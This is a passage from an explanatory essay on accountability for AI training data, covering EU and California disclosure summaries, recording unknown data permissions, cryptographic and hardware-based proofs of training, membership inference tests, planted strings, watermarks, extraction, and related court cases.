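| The data | Size bands, latest collection date and types of source, for text, images, audio and video | Sources or owners of the datasets, approximate size, types of data, collection dates and processing |
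| Permission | Limited detail on licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information |
| Enforcement | The EU's AI Office, since August 2026 | No penalty of its own |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the EU template as a "common minimal baseline". By the day a model goes on the EU market, the developer must post the summary on its own website and wherever it publicly distributes the model, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template*.

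Either summary shows roughly what kinds of data a developer used. A photographer could learn that a model was trained on scraped images, but usually not whether hers were among them or what permission the developer relied on. California's questions about copyright and licences are more direct, but a developer can answer "yes" to both without saying which works it licensed.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* graded 38 of the published EU summaries when enforcement began and found that they generally lacked enough detail for anyone to act on. The lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness, based on its own reading of the law.

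AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later found 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to have none. Some of the missing summaries may exist, because developers publish them separately and, as Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act* notes, there is no single registry. The lab also cites a Euractiv news report that the AI Office is investigating compliance, which could lead to fines.

Companies have a commercial reason to disclose little. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that some developers may be trying to comply while telling the public and competitors as little as possible. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case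 continued.

### When nobody can establish permission

Suppose the lender finds a column of applicants' employers in loans-v3. Someone bought it from a data broker years ago, but the broker has closed and nobody can find the contract. A manager might record the column as "licensed" because the lender has an invoice, but that would be a guess, and people who later relied on the record would take it as fact.

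It would be more honest to write "permission unknown", attach the invoice, and note who searched for the contract, where and when. The note matters because, as Jia and colleagues observe, evidence can be missing because nobody ever issued it, because it got lost, or because it exists but is no longer valid. Ren's test records also have separate entries for "no record found", a refusal, a withdrawal, permission for a different purpose, and a requester's claim that the person had agreed verbally. If a former employee remembers that the broker allowed training, the lender should record that as a recollection.

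EU law already allows some gaps of this kind. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model was on the market before August 2025 may leave required information out of its summary if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to find, but it must state and justify the gap. This exception doesn't make the underlying use of the data lawful.

If the lender wants to keep using the column while lawyers investigate, the audit trail should contain a waiver, which Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording for individual data sources. The record for any model trained on the column should also include the "unknown" entry, so that a department reusing the model later can find the problem.

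A claimant's lawyer could quote an honest entry against the lender. A blank could hurt the lender too, since the judge in *Bartz* held the gaps in Anthropic's records against the company. If the column adds little to the model's accuracy, the lender would do better to retrain without it than to defend an honest entry or a blank.

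## Proving which data trained a model

Suppose the lender drops the employer column, saves the result as loans-v6 and logs that it trained a new model, credit-v10, on that file. A regulator can open loans-v6 and confirm that the column is gone, but neither the file nor its hash shows what the lender trained credit-v10 on. If a model trained on loans-v6 predicted worse than the old model, an analyst could have trained credit-v10 on the old file and logged loans-v6 anyway.

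Some researchers argue that outsiders should be able to check a developer's record of its training data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pointed out that customers and regulators were relying on trust and reputation, and that a developer could falsify what it reported. They were thinking mainly of large models, including military ones, where rival countries have no reason to believe each other.

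A training-data proof is evidence that someone else can check about whether a developer trained a model on certain data. It is most useful where a developer has much to gain by lying or where nobody can punish the liar. The argument for such proofs is weaker for an ordinary lender. A regulator can make the lender's staff swear that its training log is accurate, as Everalbum's had to swear to deletions, and few people would risk prison for a slightly better credit model.

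### A prover and a verifier

Choi and colleagues describe a prover who trains a model and gives a verifier a transcript containing the training data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier tests whether these lead to the final model. A good procedure accepts almost every honest transcript and rejects almost every false one.

The obvious test is to repeat the whole training run. This is probably also the best test for credit-v10, since a typical credit model trains in minutes and a regulator may be entitled to see the data. For a large language model, repeating the run would cost as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. A faithful repeat also ends with slightly different weights (the numbers that make up the model) because of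 small differences in how chips carry out the arithmetic.

A procedure that takes less compute must establish that the checkpoints came from training on the declared data (faithfulness) and that the prover can't find a different dataset that would also lead to the same final model (uniqueness). Without some rule about how training starts, for instance, a prover could claim that the "random" starting weights happened to be the finished model.

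To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data itself. The prover calculates a seed from the hash of every record and a random number:

seed = H(H(record 1), H(record 2), …, random number)

Changing one character in one record changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the training order. The prover therefore can't observe how training is going and then write records to steer it. Researchers have shown that training logs can be faked in principle, although a 2024 re-evaluation found that the existing attempts could be detected.

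### What the 2023 tests caught

For faithfulness, Choi and colleagues used the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen. They measured this for each record at each checkpoint:

memorisation = average error on held-out data − error on this record

The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (weights) on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They saved 18 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each stretch of data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it and then faded. Published checkpoints from the Pythia models, with up to 1 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, more clearly in the larger models. A verifier who samples 1 percent of the data can look for this pattern at every checkpoint. The new tests would add about 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training.

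The researchers then made false transcripts of several kinds. When they joined two separate training runs, the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no memory of the data from before it. When they invented checkpoints between two real ones, the memorisation pattern was missing. They also claimed to have trained on data that they had left out, and the test could distinguish a complete segment from one missing 5 percent of its data.

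Undeclared extra data was harder to find. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which records to try. In the experiment, adding 50 percent more web text to one segment, or 5 percent of code from GitHub, made the weights move suspiciously far, and re-running the segment confirmed the mismatch. But Choi and colleagues expected that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. They concluded that their method could not yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, either of which may need only a little data.

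They listed other limits. The verifier must see the developer's data, weights and code, and needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. They offered no mathematical guarantee and called their tests an opening proposal.

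### The arithmetic of spot checks

Re-running a segment is the most direct check, and later designs have made cheating harder. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying scientists' training runs, the trainer divides the run into segments, hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and submits the root. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will check. The draw uses a number that didn't exist when the trainer submitted the root, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. A trainer who knew the choice in advance could be honest in those segments and cheat in the rest.

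For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps on the declared data and compares the result with the checkpoint the trainer saved. The verifier then divides the difference between the two checkpoints by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the trainer reported the segment honestly, the only difference is a small one caused by the hardware.

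If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Each segment the verifier draws has probability 1 − f of being honest, so the probability that all k are honest is (1 − f)^k. This formula treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the run has many more segments than the verifier checks.

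| Share of segments that are false | 30 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Spot checks work well against a lie that affects the whole run. If the lender had secretly trained a neural network on the employer column, nearly every segment would be false, so one check would probably find it.

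Spot checks are poor at detecting a small addition to the training data. If a run has 10,000 segments and one is false, a verifier who re-runs 300 will miss it 97 times out of 100. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the verifier would have to re-run 9,500. If Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run were divided into 10,000 segments, each would contain about 880,000 tokens, enough for several novels. A passed spot check therefore gives an author little assurance that a developer did not use her book.

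Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the verifier recognises every false segment it re-runs. A few undeclared records in a large segment might change the weights less than hardware variation does. Still, a 3 percent chance of discovery may deter a developer with a lot to lose.

### Recording every step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step and re-run about 1 percent of the steps while training continues. At each step, their software multiplies the weights by a fixed grid of numbers to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes the result. It also hashes the batch of data and the optimiser state (the information the training method carries from one step to the next). The model's hash at the end of one step must match its hash at the start of the next, so a trainer can't easily change the model in between.

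The tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system caught nearly every attempt to replace, add or remove data in the amounts that other research has found are enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. The statistical test from 2023 rarely detected additions, as its designers had warned.

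Because the record includes hashes of the data, someone who has the record can also check whether training used a particular text. Mr B, for example, could check whether it used the data on his own loan. But the record is reliable only if the steps are recorded truthfully, and re-running a sample of them can miss false ones. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being re-run, a single false step will usually go undetected, while the chance that all 300 of 300 false steps go undetected is about 5 percent.

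The fast version also depends on a sealed program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or change its code without breaking the record, which is a lot to assume about a determined company with full control of the machine. They describe another version that uses cryptographic proof and avoids this assumption, but the speeds they report are for the sealed program.

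### Proving training without showing the data

The lender may be unable to share its borrowers' records with an outsider, and may not want to reveal its model. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the statement is that running a known training method on a certain hidden dataset produced a certain hidden model.

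The lender first commits to the dataset D and the model M. A commitment resembles a hash, but the lender mixes in a secret random number so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses. The lender can't later swap in a different file. The statement to prove then has three parts:

- C₁ is a commitment to D
- C₂ is a commitment to M
- M = Train(D)

Next, the lender turns the training into a long list of equations between hidden numbers, such as "this error equals that prediction minus that outcome". If training followed the rules, every equation balances. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the amounts by which the equations fail to balance. Many proof systems use some version of the following check. The verifier picks a random number z after the lender has committed, and the lender must show that:

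e₁z + e₂z² + … + eₙzⁿ = 0

If all the errors are zero, this holds for any z. If any error is nonzero, it holds for at most n values of z, and the verifier picks z from so many possible values that the lender has almost no chance of passing. Cryptographic methods let the lender pass this check without revealing the hidden numbers.

This removes the weakness of spot checks. Even one false step in a million makes the proof fail, except with negligible probability, so a small undeclared addition is no easier to hide than a large one. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the public part of the proof effectively contains the training process, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

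### A proof for a credit model

Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, built such a proof for XGBoost, a method widely used in finance. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, with each new tree built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree sorts borrowers with questions such as "Is income below 20,000?" until they reach an end point, or leaf, which adds to or subtracts from their score.

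A proof that repeated the whole search for the best questions would take a great deal of computation. Melissaris and colleagues avoid this by starting from the finished trees. Their proof passes every borrower through each tree to find the leaf they reach, and adds up the errors of the borrowers at each leaf. It checks that each leaf has the right value for those errors and that, at each branching point, no other available question would have separated the borrowers better. These checks establish that XGBoost would have produced exactly these trees from the committed data.

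The researchers tested the system on a public dataset of 30,001 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted, with 23 facts about each. Producing the proof for a model with 100 trees took about 22 minutes on a fast local network and 38 minutes on a slower connection, and the two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes. A lender could easily produce such a proof once for each model version, especially since the time hardly rose when the researchers added more records in another test, though it did rise in proportion to the number of trees.

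The proof works only for a version of XGBoost that uses fixed-point arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of binary places. A lender that had trained credit-v7 in the ordinary way would have to retrain the model before proving anything, though in tests the fixed-point version's accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the usual version's. The proof is also interactive, so the lender and regulator must both be online while it runs, and it leaves the regulator no file to pass to Ms A or a court for checking. Melissaris and colleagues suggest a non-interactive version as future work, but proving would take longer.

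Melissaris and colleagues also show that a proof's design can contain mistakes. The numbers in these systems wrap around at a maximum, like the hours on a clock. In some earlier proofs, a cheat could have used this to pass off a smaller number as a larger one. In a credit model, that could hide a tree with the wrong question. The researchers added checks on the size of the numbers to prevent this. A regulator who can't follow the mathematics has to trust that experts have found any other mistakes.

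### How far the proofs scale

Training a neural network involves far more arithmetic than building decision trees, and proving it takes more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, including Kaizen (2024), which proves full training steps for a neural network. For an image model with 10.1 million parameters, Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove each step, but checking the proof takes 130 milliseconds.

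A full run can have hundreds of thousands of steps. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving a complete run for the same type of image model would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and hard to use for the routine training of large models.

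Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove because developers often leave the original model unchanged and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves each step and combines the proofs into one. A step took 16.8 seconds with a smaller adapter and 31.2 seconds with a larger one. The final proof was 4.1 to 5.7 megabytes and took less than 200 milliseconds to check. When the researchers secretly changed the training settings, the proof failed at once. The fine-tuned models were slightly worse than ordinary ones at predicting text.

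These figures would be manageable for a company that fine-tunes a chatbot for mortgage customers. Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours, and the company could shorten that by using more machines.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds | 1.63 MB |
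| Melissaris and colleagues | A whole training run | 100 decision trees, 30,001 records | 22–38 minutes | No file; 61 GB exchanged |
| Akgül and colleagues | Fine-tuning, step by step | Adapter for a language model | 17–31 seconds a step | 4.1–5.7 MB for the run |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's performance | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds | 17–20 MiB |

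The last row has much larger models and short proving times because it concerns a different claim. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training took, because the proof doesn't cover training. Liang and colleagues timed the parts of the calculation separately, on made-up numbers, and added up the times. Tan and colleagues take a similar shortcut for their image model, proving a measure of its quality in about 89 minutes instead of the 13 years for the full run.

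*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts such proofs in a separate class from proofs of training. Marketing can obscure this distinction. A company could advertise a model as "verified" when the proof covers its test results but none of its training data.

### Trusting the chip instead

A developer can avoid most of this overhead by using hardware attestation to provide evidence of the training. The training runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory, so even the computer's operating system can't read the data inside. For attestation, the hardware measures the loaded software when the environment starts, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with a key traceable to the manufacturer. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the approved software.

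In the lender's case, the approved program could hash loans-v6, train credit-v10 on it and sign a statement linking the two. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such a scheme by the company EQTY Lab. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs any data or code later loaded for training. This approach doesn't require the software to turn every calculation into equations.

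According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most of the protected environments now available run on ordinary processors, which are often too slow for training large models. The paper proposes doing the heavy work on a fast, unprotected graphics chip and repeating a random part of it in the protected area. As with other spot checks, the chance of catching cheating then depends on how much of the work is repeated. Newer graphics chips can join the protected area themselves. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's chips encrypt their links with the main processor and with each other, and supply their own attestation reports.

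The regulator now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the lender's log. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on how well the protected environment is built and whether the list of approved software is up to date. Someone also has to read that software to check that it isn't deceptive, because a correct measurement proves only which program ran. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) object in *ZKPROV* that the hardware relies on centralised trust and remains open to side-channel attacks, in which an intruder works out secrets from things like timing or power use.

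A lender and its national regulator can usually reasonably trust a chipmaker, since it gains nothing from helping one lender cheat. Two rival states would find this harder if the chips come from one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers checks between such states, including re-running random parts of the declared work. For this check, the developer must trust someone else to run its code on its data. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither kind of trust but is still too slow for the largest training runs.

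Akgül and colleagues combined these methods by running their software in a protected environment, which added 3 to 6 percent to the running time. They used the hardware to check that nobody had modified the program that selected the data, and the proof to check the calculations.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even if the lender gives the regulator a flawless proof that credit-v10 was trained on the committed file loans-v6, the regulator still has to establish that credit-v10 is the model that scores applicants, because the lender could be using a different one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs of inference, which show that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. If the lender produced one of these proofs for each score, it could link each decision to credit-v10.

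The larger problem is that a proof of training starts from a committed file and does not establish whether the data in it is authentic. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that it is, and they do not consider attacks in which a developer forges the dataset or chooses it freely. They say earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption.

The records may be false even if the proof is valid. If the credit bureau had swapped the debts of two past borrowers, the proof would confirm that the lender had trained on the mistake. The lender could also have made up a thousand borrowers before committing to the file.

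The data may also be unlawful. Akgül and colleagues include a licence label in the hash of each record, and their system can enforce a rule that training uses only records with approved labels. This improves on a policy document that nobody checks. But a label can be wrong, as the MIT licence on Books3 was, and a valid proof could then show that every record used in training had an approved label even though some of the records were pirated books.

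Finally, the lender may have chosen the data dishonestly. Suppose an analyst uses the employer column to delete past borrowers from certain companies, then deletes the column and commits to what is left. The training never uses the column, and the proof is valid, but the column has still shaped the model. To detect this, the regulator would need records of how the lender prepared the file, or a proof that covers the preparation too. Even that proof would have to begin with some earlier file.

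One partial remedy is for someone other than the developer to vouch for the data. Namazi and colleagues propose that an authority, such as a hospital, sign the datasets it approves for training. Their system then links a model to a signed dataset without revealing the dataset's contents. To save time, the system doesn't prove every training step, and they describe the result as a statistical guarantee.

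The credit bureau could similarly sign each borrower's file. The lender could then prove that every bureau record in loans-v6 had a valid signature. This would prevent it from inventing or altering bureau records, but not from leaving some out. The signature alone would show that a file came from the bureau, but not that the lender had permission to train on it or that its contents were accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York.

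## Identifying training data without the developer's records

Only the developer can produce a training proof, so outsiders need its cooperation to get one. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a language model on her book lacks that cooperation, but she can often query the finished model. If she could determine from its answers whether the book was used, outsiders would depend much less on developers' records, and the case for making companies keep them would weaken.

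She may have no other way to find out. In a lawsuit that thirteen authors brought against Meta, the company's published answers about its Llama 2 model described its mix of training data as "intentionally withheld for competitive reasons", according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026).

### Guessing from the model's errors

Training reduces a model's errors on its training data, so the model tends to fit those examples better than similar examples outside that data. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a particular example was in the training data. In the simplest test, someone gives the model a passage, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and concludes that the passage was in the training data if the average error falls below a cutoff. Choi and colleagues relied on the same effect, but they had checkpoints saved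 during training, when the effect is strongest.

The two rates that matter for a test like this are the true positive rate, which is the share of training examples it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other examples it flags by mistake. A stricter cutoff lowers both.

A test for identifying training data can have good average accuracy and still be useless. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried the simplest test on a model that classifies small photographs. With equal numbers of training photos and other photos, the test was right 60 percent of the time. It should have been most reliable for the 1 percent of photos with the lowest errors, but only 48 percent of those came from the training data. With a cutoff strict enough that the test flagged only 0.1 percent of the other photos, it identified no training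 photos. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) reports that researchers now largely agree on judging these tests by how much training data they identify at a very low false positive rate.

A test with a low false positive rate can still mislead when few of the tested documents were in the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a test that flagged 15.6 percent of the scientific papers in a model's training data and 1 percent of the papers outside it. The table applies those rates to 10,000 papers.

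| Papers in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 780 | 50 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 156 | 90 | 63% |
| 100 | 16 | 99 | 14% |

In the last row, about six of every seven accusations are false.

Mr B wants to know whether the lender trained credit-v7 on his loan. This is harder to establish because other borrowers' records may be almost identical to his. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often wrongly flag records that closely resemble training examples, with false positive rates up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset. They imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of flagged records and the company responds with similar records that the test also flags but that it can prove it never used. They would use such tests to guide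 an investigation but not as the only proof. Even if a training record matched Mr B's known details exactly, the lender could deny that it was his. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that such a record might belong to someone else unless the training data cover everyone.

### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that better tests won't solve the novelist's problem. To convince a judge, she has to show that her test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used her book:

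false positive rate = chance that the test flags the book, given a model trained without it

To measure how often the test wrongly flags her book, a writer would have to train many models like the developer's but without the book, and count how often the test flagged it anyway. She doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and training even one such model would cost too much. So she can't state the false positive rate, and without it a judge can't tell how strong the evidence is.

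The argument depends on the premise that no comparison is available, since few people would dispute that a judge needs an error rate, and the formula is only a definition. That premise is false for a small model, because the lender could retrain credit-v7 without Mr B's loan hundreds of times in a day or two. But anyone who had the data to do that could look for his name in the file instead.

Researchers who train their own language models can also make the comparison, and their results suggest that it would help the novelist less than she might hope. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on different random selections of text. They then measured how often their test scored a random training text above a random text that was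 not used in training. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Under typical training conditions, the test was always right less than 70 percent of the time, and for the largest model the figure was about 55 percent. The test worked better when the training data was repeated. When a small model was trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the figure rose from 62 to 74 percent.

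Without comparison models, some researchers have compared the documents they suspect were used in training with articles published after the developer collected its data, which the model can't have seen. Because these articles mention new events and people, a model may predict them less accurately than the older documents even if it saw neither. Earlier studies reported high success rates with this method, but later work found that most of the tests did no better than guessing once the two sets of documents were similar.

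Another idea is to test whether a model predicts a published text better than its unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a model could do so without having been trained on the text. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have written about "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. A fair comparison would need a version of the web that discussed Leo Osborne instead. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel, which some authors have cited against OpenAI, is weak evidence that the company trained it on the novel.

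### Planted strings

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, and the most exact is a random string planted before training. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one at random and hides it in the code of an article's web page. After a company releases a model, the newspaper measures the model's error on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest error to highest.

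If the published string had no influence on the model, the lottery had nothing to do with the ranking, so the published string is no likelier to come first than any other. It would do so by chance once in 1,000 times. More generally:

chance of finishing in the top k by luck ≤ k ÷ number of strings

A place in the top ten would therefore be evidence with a false positive rate of at most 1 percent. The newspaper doesn't have to train a comparison model, because it could just as easily have published any of the 999 unused strings.

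The calculation holds only if the draw was random and the string is so meaningless that nobody copies it elsewhere. The newspaper must also prove that it made the draw before it saw the model. Otherwise it could test thousands of strings and claim to have published whichever gave the best result. The newspaper therefore needs a good record of its own, even if the developer has none. It could deposit a hash of the list and the chosen string with an outsider, as the lender did with its audit trail.

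The odds also apply to only one claimant. If 1,000 newspapers ran this test on a model that had used none of their articles, the string from about one of them would probably come first by chance. Jia and colleagues cite a benchmark, DWBench, in which a method for marking data looked reliable for one owner but produced false claims when many owners tested the same model. A longer list of strings would make false matches less likely.

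A developer can program its crawler to skip hidden text, and planting a string in a book now can't help show that a company trained on a copy it made in 2022. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes planting text that changes how a model answers certain questions, but this text must also be in the document before training.

### Watermarks and long passages

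A watermark is spread throughout the text. Software uses a random seed to sort words into "green" and "red" and slightly favours the green ones as it writes. A model trained on enough of this text learns this preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage had 28 green words when about 9 were expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

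They report that detection works when as little as 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, 5 percent would be 440 million tokens, or thousands of novels. A company that sells large amounts of machine-written text might use this method, but to use it, a novelist would have to let software choose some of her words.

Extraction needs no preparation. The novelist gives the model a short prompt and sees whether it produces a long passage from her book. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound:

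chance of a false match ≲ prompts tried ÷ plausible continuations

If someone tries 100 prompts and each could plausibly lead to any of a billion continuations, the chance that the model reproduces a passage by luck is about one in 10 million. This bound assumes that all continuations are equally likely, so it fails for predictable text such as "1 2 3 4", which any decent model will continue with "5 6 7 8". Researchers therefore look for unusual passages of around 50 tokens, or two or three sentences.

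Extraction is probably the most persuasive evidence for a judge, who can compare the model's output with the original. But it works only for text that the model has memorised. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) states that people can extract exact or nearly exact text of some copyrighted works from some models. A match also doesn't identify the source, because the model may have learned a famous page from a fan site that quoted it.

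### Newer replies

The strongest reply to Zhang and colleagues uses random strings that are already on the web. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) observe that code and discussion sites contain many hashes and shortened links. Because anyone can generate more strings of the same kind, the existing ones can be used in place of deliberately planted strings.

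They took 100 such strings from each dataset, generated 127 alternatives for each string and tested four open models. In their main results, the method identified all 31 sets of training data and produced no false positives in seven checks on other data. Seven checks are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1 percent, so the case for the method depends mainly on its reasoning, which requires the alternatives to match exactly. Mismatches as small as wrong capitalisation caused false positives. The method also seems open to the Harry Potter objection, since the hash of a popular program may appear on many sites. It would not help the novelist, whose book probably contains no hashes.

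Niu and colleagues return to using comparison documents, but they bound the error this can introduce. If the intended false positive rate is α, the actual rate is at most α + δ, where δ measures how far the comparison documents are from being interchangeable with unseen target documents. In their tests δ was probably small, because the dataset's creators had held some papers out of training. A publisher in a dispute has no such set and no direct way to measure δ. When the researchers compared medical records with a sample that had too many long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded their 10 percent limit in one setting.

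Their method is much better at testing a collection than a single document. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, it detected a difference in about 75 percent of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100, but it could identify fewer than one in ten of the individual training papers. Testing collections could help a journal publisher with thousands of articles, provided that nothing else, such as topic or date, explains the difference. The method also worked better on fine-tuning data. It identified 53 percent of the medical records that a model had been fine-tuned on twice, at a 1 percent false positive rate.

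A developer can weaken these tests by rewording its data. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, had AI models paraphrase the training text before fine-tuning. The nine tests became much less accurate, although the fine-tuned models retained the underlying knowledge. The tests still detected some signal in certain settings, but the researchers conclude that membership inference isn't enough on its own for a copyright dispute.

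### What courts have used

Courts have had few chances to judge this kind of evidence. Lemley and Cooper report that more than 100 lawsuits over generative AI are pending. But *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts only four AI copyright cases, besides one on appeal, that have reached summary judgment, where a judge may decide a case without a trial. In one of these, *Bartz*, the ruling relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model, according to Ertan and colleagues.

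A copyright case brought by authors against the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML shows how much documents can matter. In August 2025 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the claim about Databricks' DBRX models because the authors had offered no facts about what materials the company used, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants Mosaic ML’s partial motion to dismiss copyright claims* (2025). The authors tried again with statements by Databricks employees and evidence from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant material. In April 2026 the judge let the claim proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2026).

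The authors now alleged that Databricks had copied their books while developing DBRX, not that the books were in its final training data. No test of the finished model could detect such copying.

In the same litigation, the authors' proposed expert says that a model memorised their works. In July 2026 the defendants asked the judge to reject him, arguing that he had prompted ChatGPT and repeated its conclusions (Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert*, 2026). The authors replied that using a language model for testing was no reason to exclude him (Mealey's *Authors*, 2026). Asking one chatbot what another has memorised has no known false positive rate.

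In April 2026 an American judge let Getty's trademark claims against Stability AI proceed, partly because Stability's image generator had produced distorted Getty watermarks, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The judge's point was that the watermarks could confuse customers, but they also strongly suggest that Getty's pictures were in the training data.

### Absence and permission

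A planted string or a long extracted passage can be good evidence that some copy of a text reached the training data. A negative result is much weaker evidence that no copy did. The text may have appeared only once in training and left little trace in the model, or the developer may have reworded it. Rossi and colleagues treat a negative result as inconclusive, and the test by Niu and colleagues missed more than 84 percent of the training papers at its strictest setting.

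Carlini and colleagues found something close to a test that shows when a photo was not in the training data. None of the 1 percent of photos on which their model made the largest errors had been used for training. But they knew exactly what was in that dataset. The novelist could apply this result to her novel only if she knew how often models trained on it would still predict it badly, and she can't train those models either.

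The lender's regulator wants to know whether credit-v10 was trained without the employer column. Querying the model might reveal that the column was used but couldn't confirm that it wasn't, so the regulator still needs records or a training proof. The tests are more useful for checking records. If a newspaper's planted string ranks first and the developer's log lists no copy of that newspaper, the log is probably incomplete.

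Testing a model cannot show whether its developer had permission to use the training data, because a licence does not affect the weights. If Anthropic had trained one model on a scan of a book it had bought and another on an identical pirated file, the two models could have the same weights, though the judge in *Bartz* treated purchased and pirated copies very differently.

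## The case for judging outcomes and explanations instead

Ms A would probably rather have the right decision, or a plain statement of what she has to change to get a loan, than the lender's whole audit trail. A rival view of accountability starts from that preference. On this view, people need decisions that are correct, fair and open to challenge, so a forum should test the decisions and have them explained, and worry less about how someone built the software.

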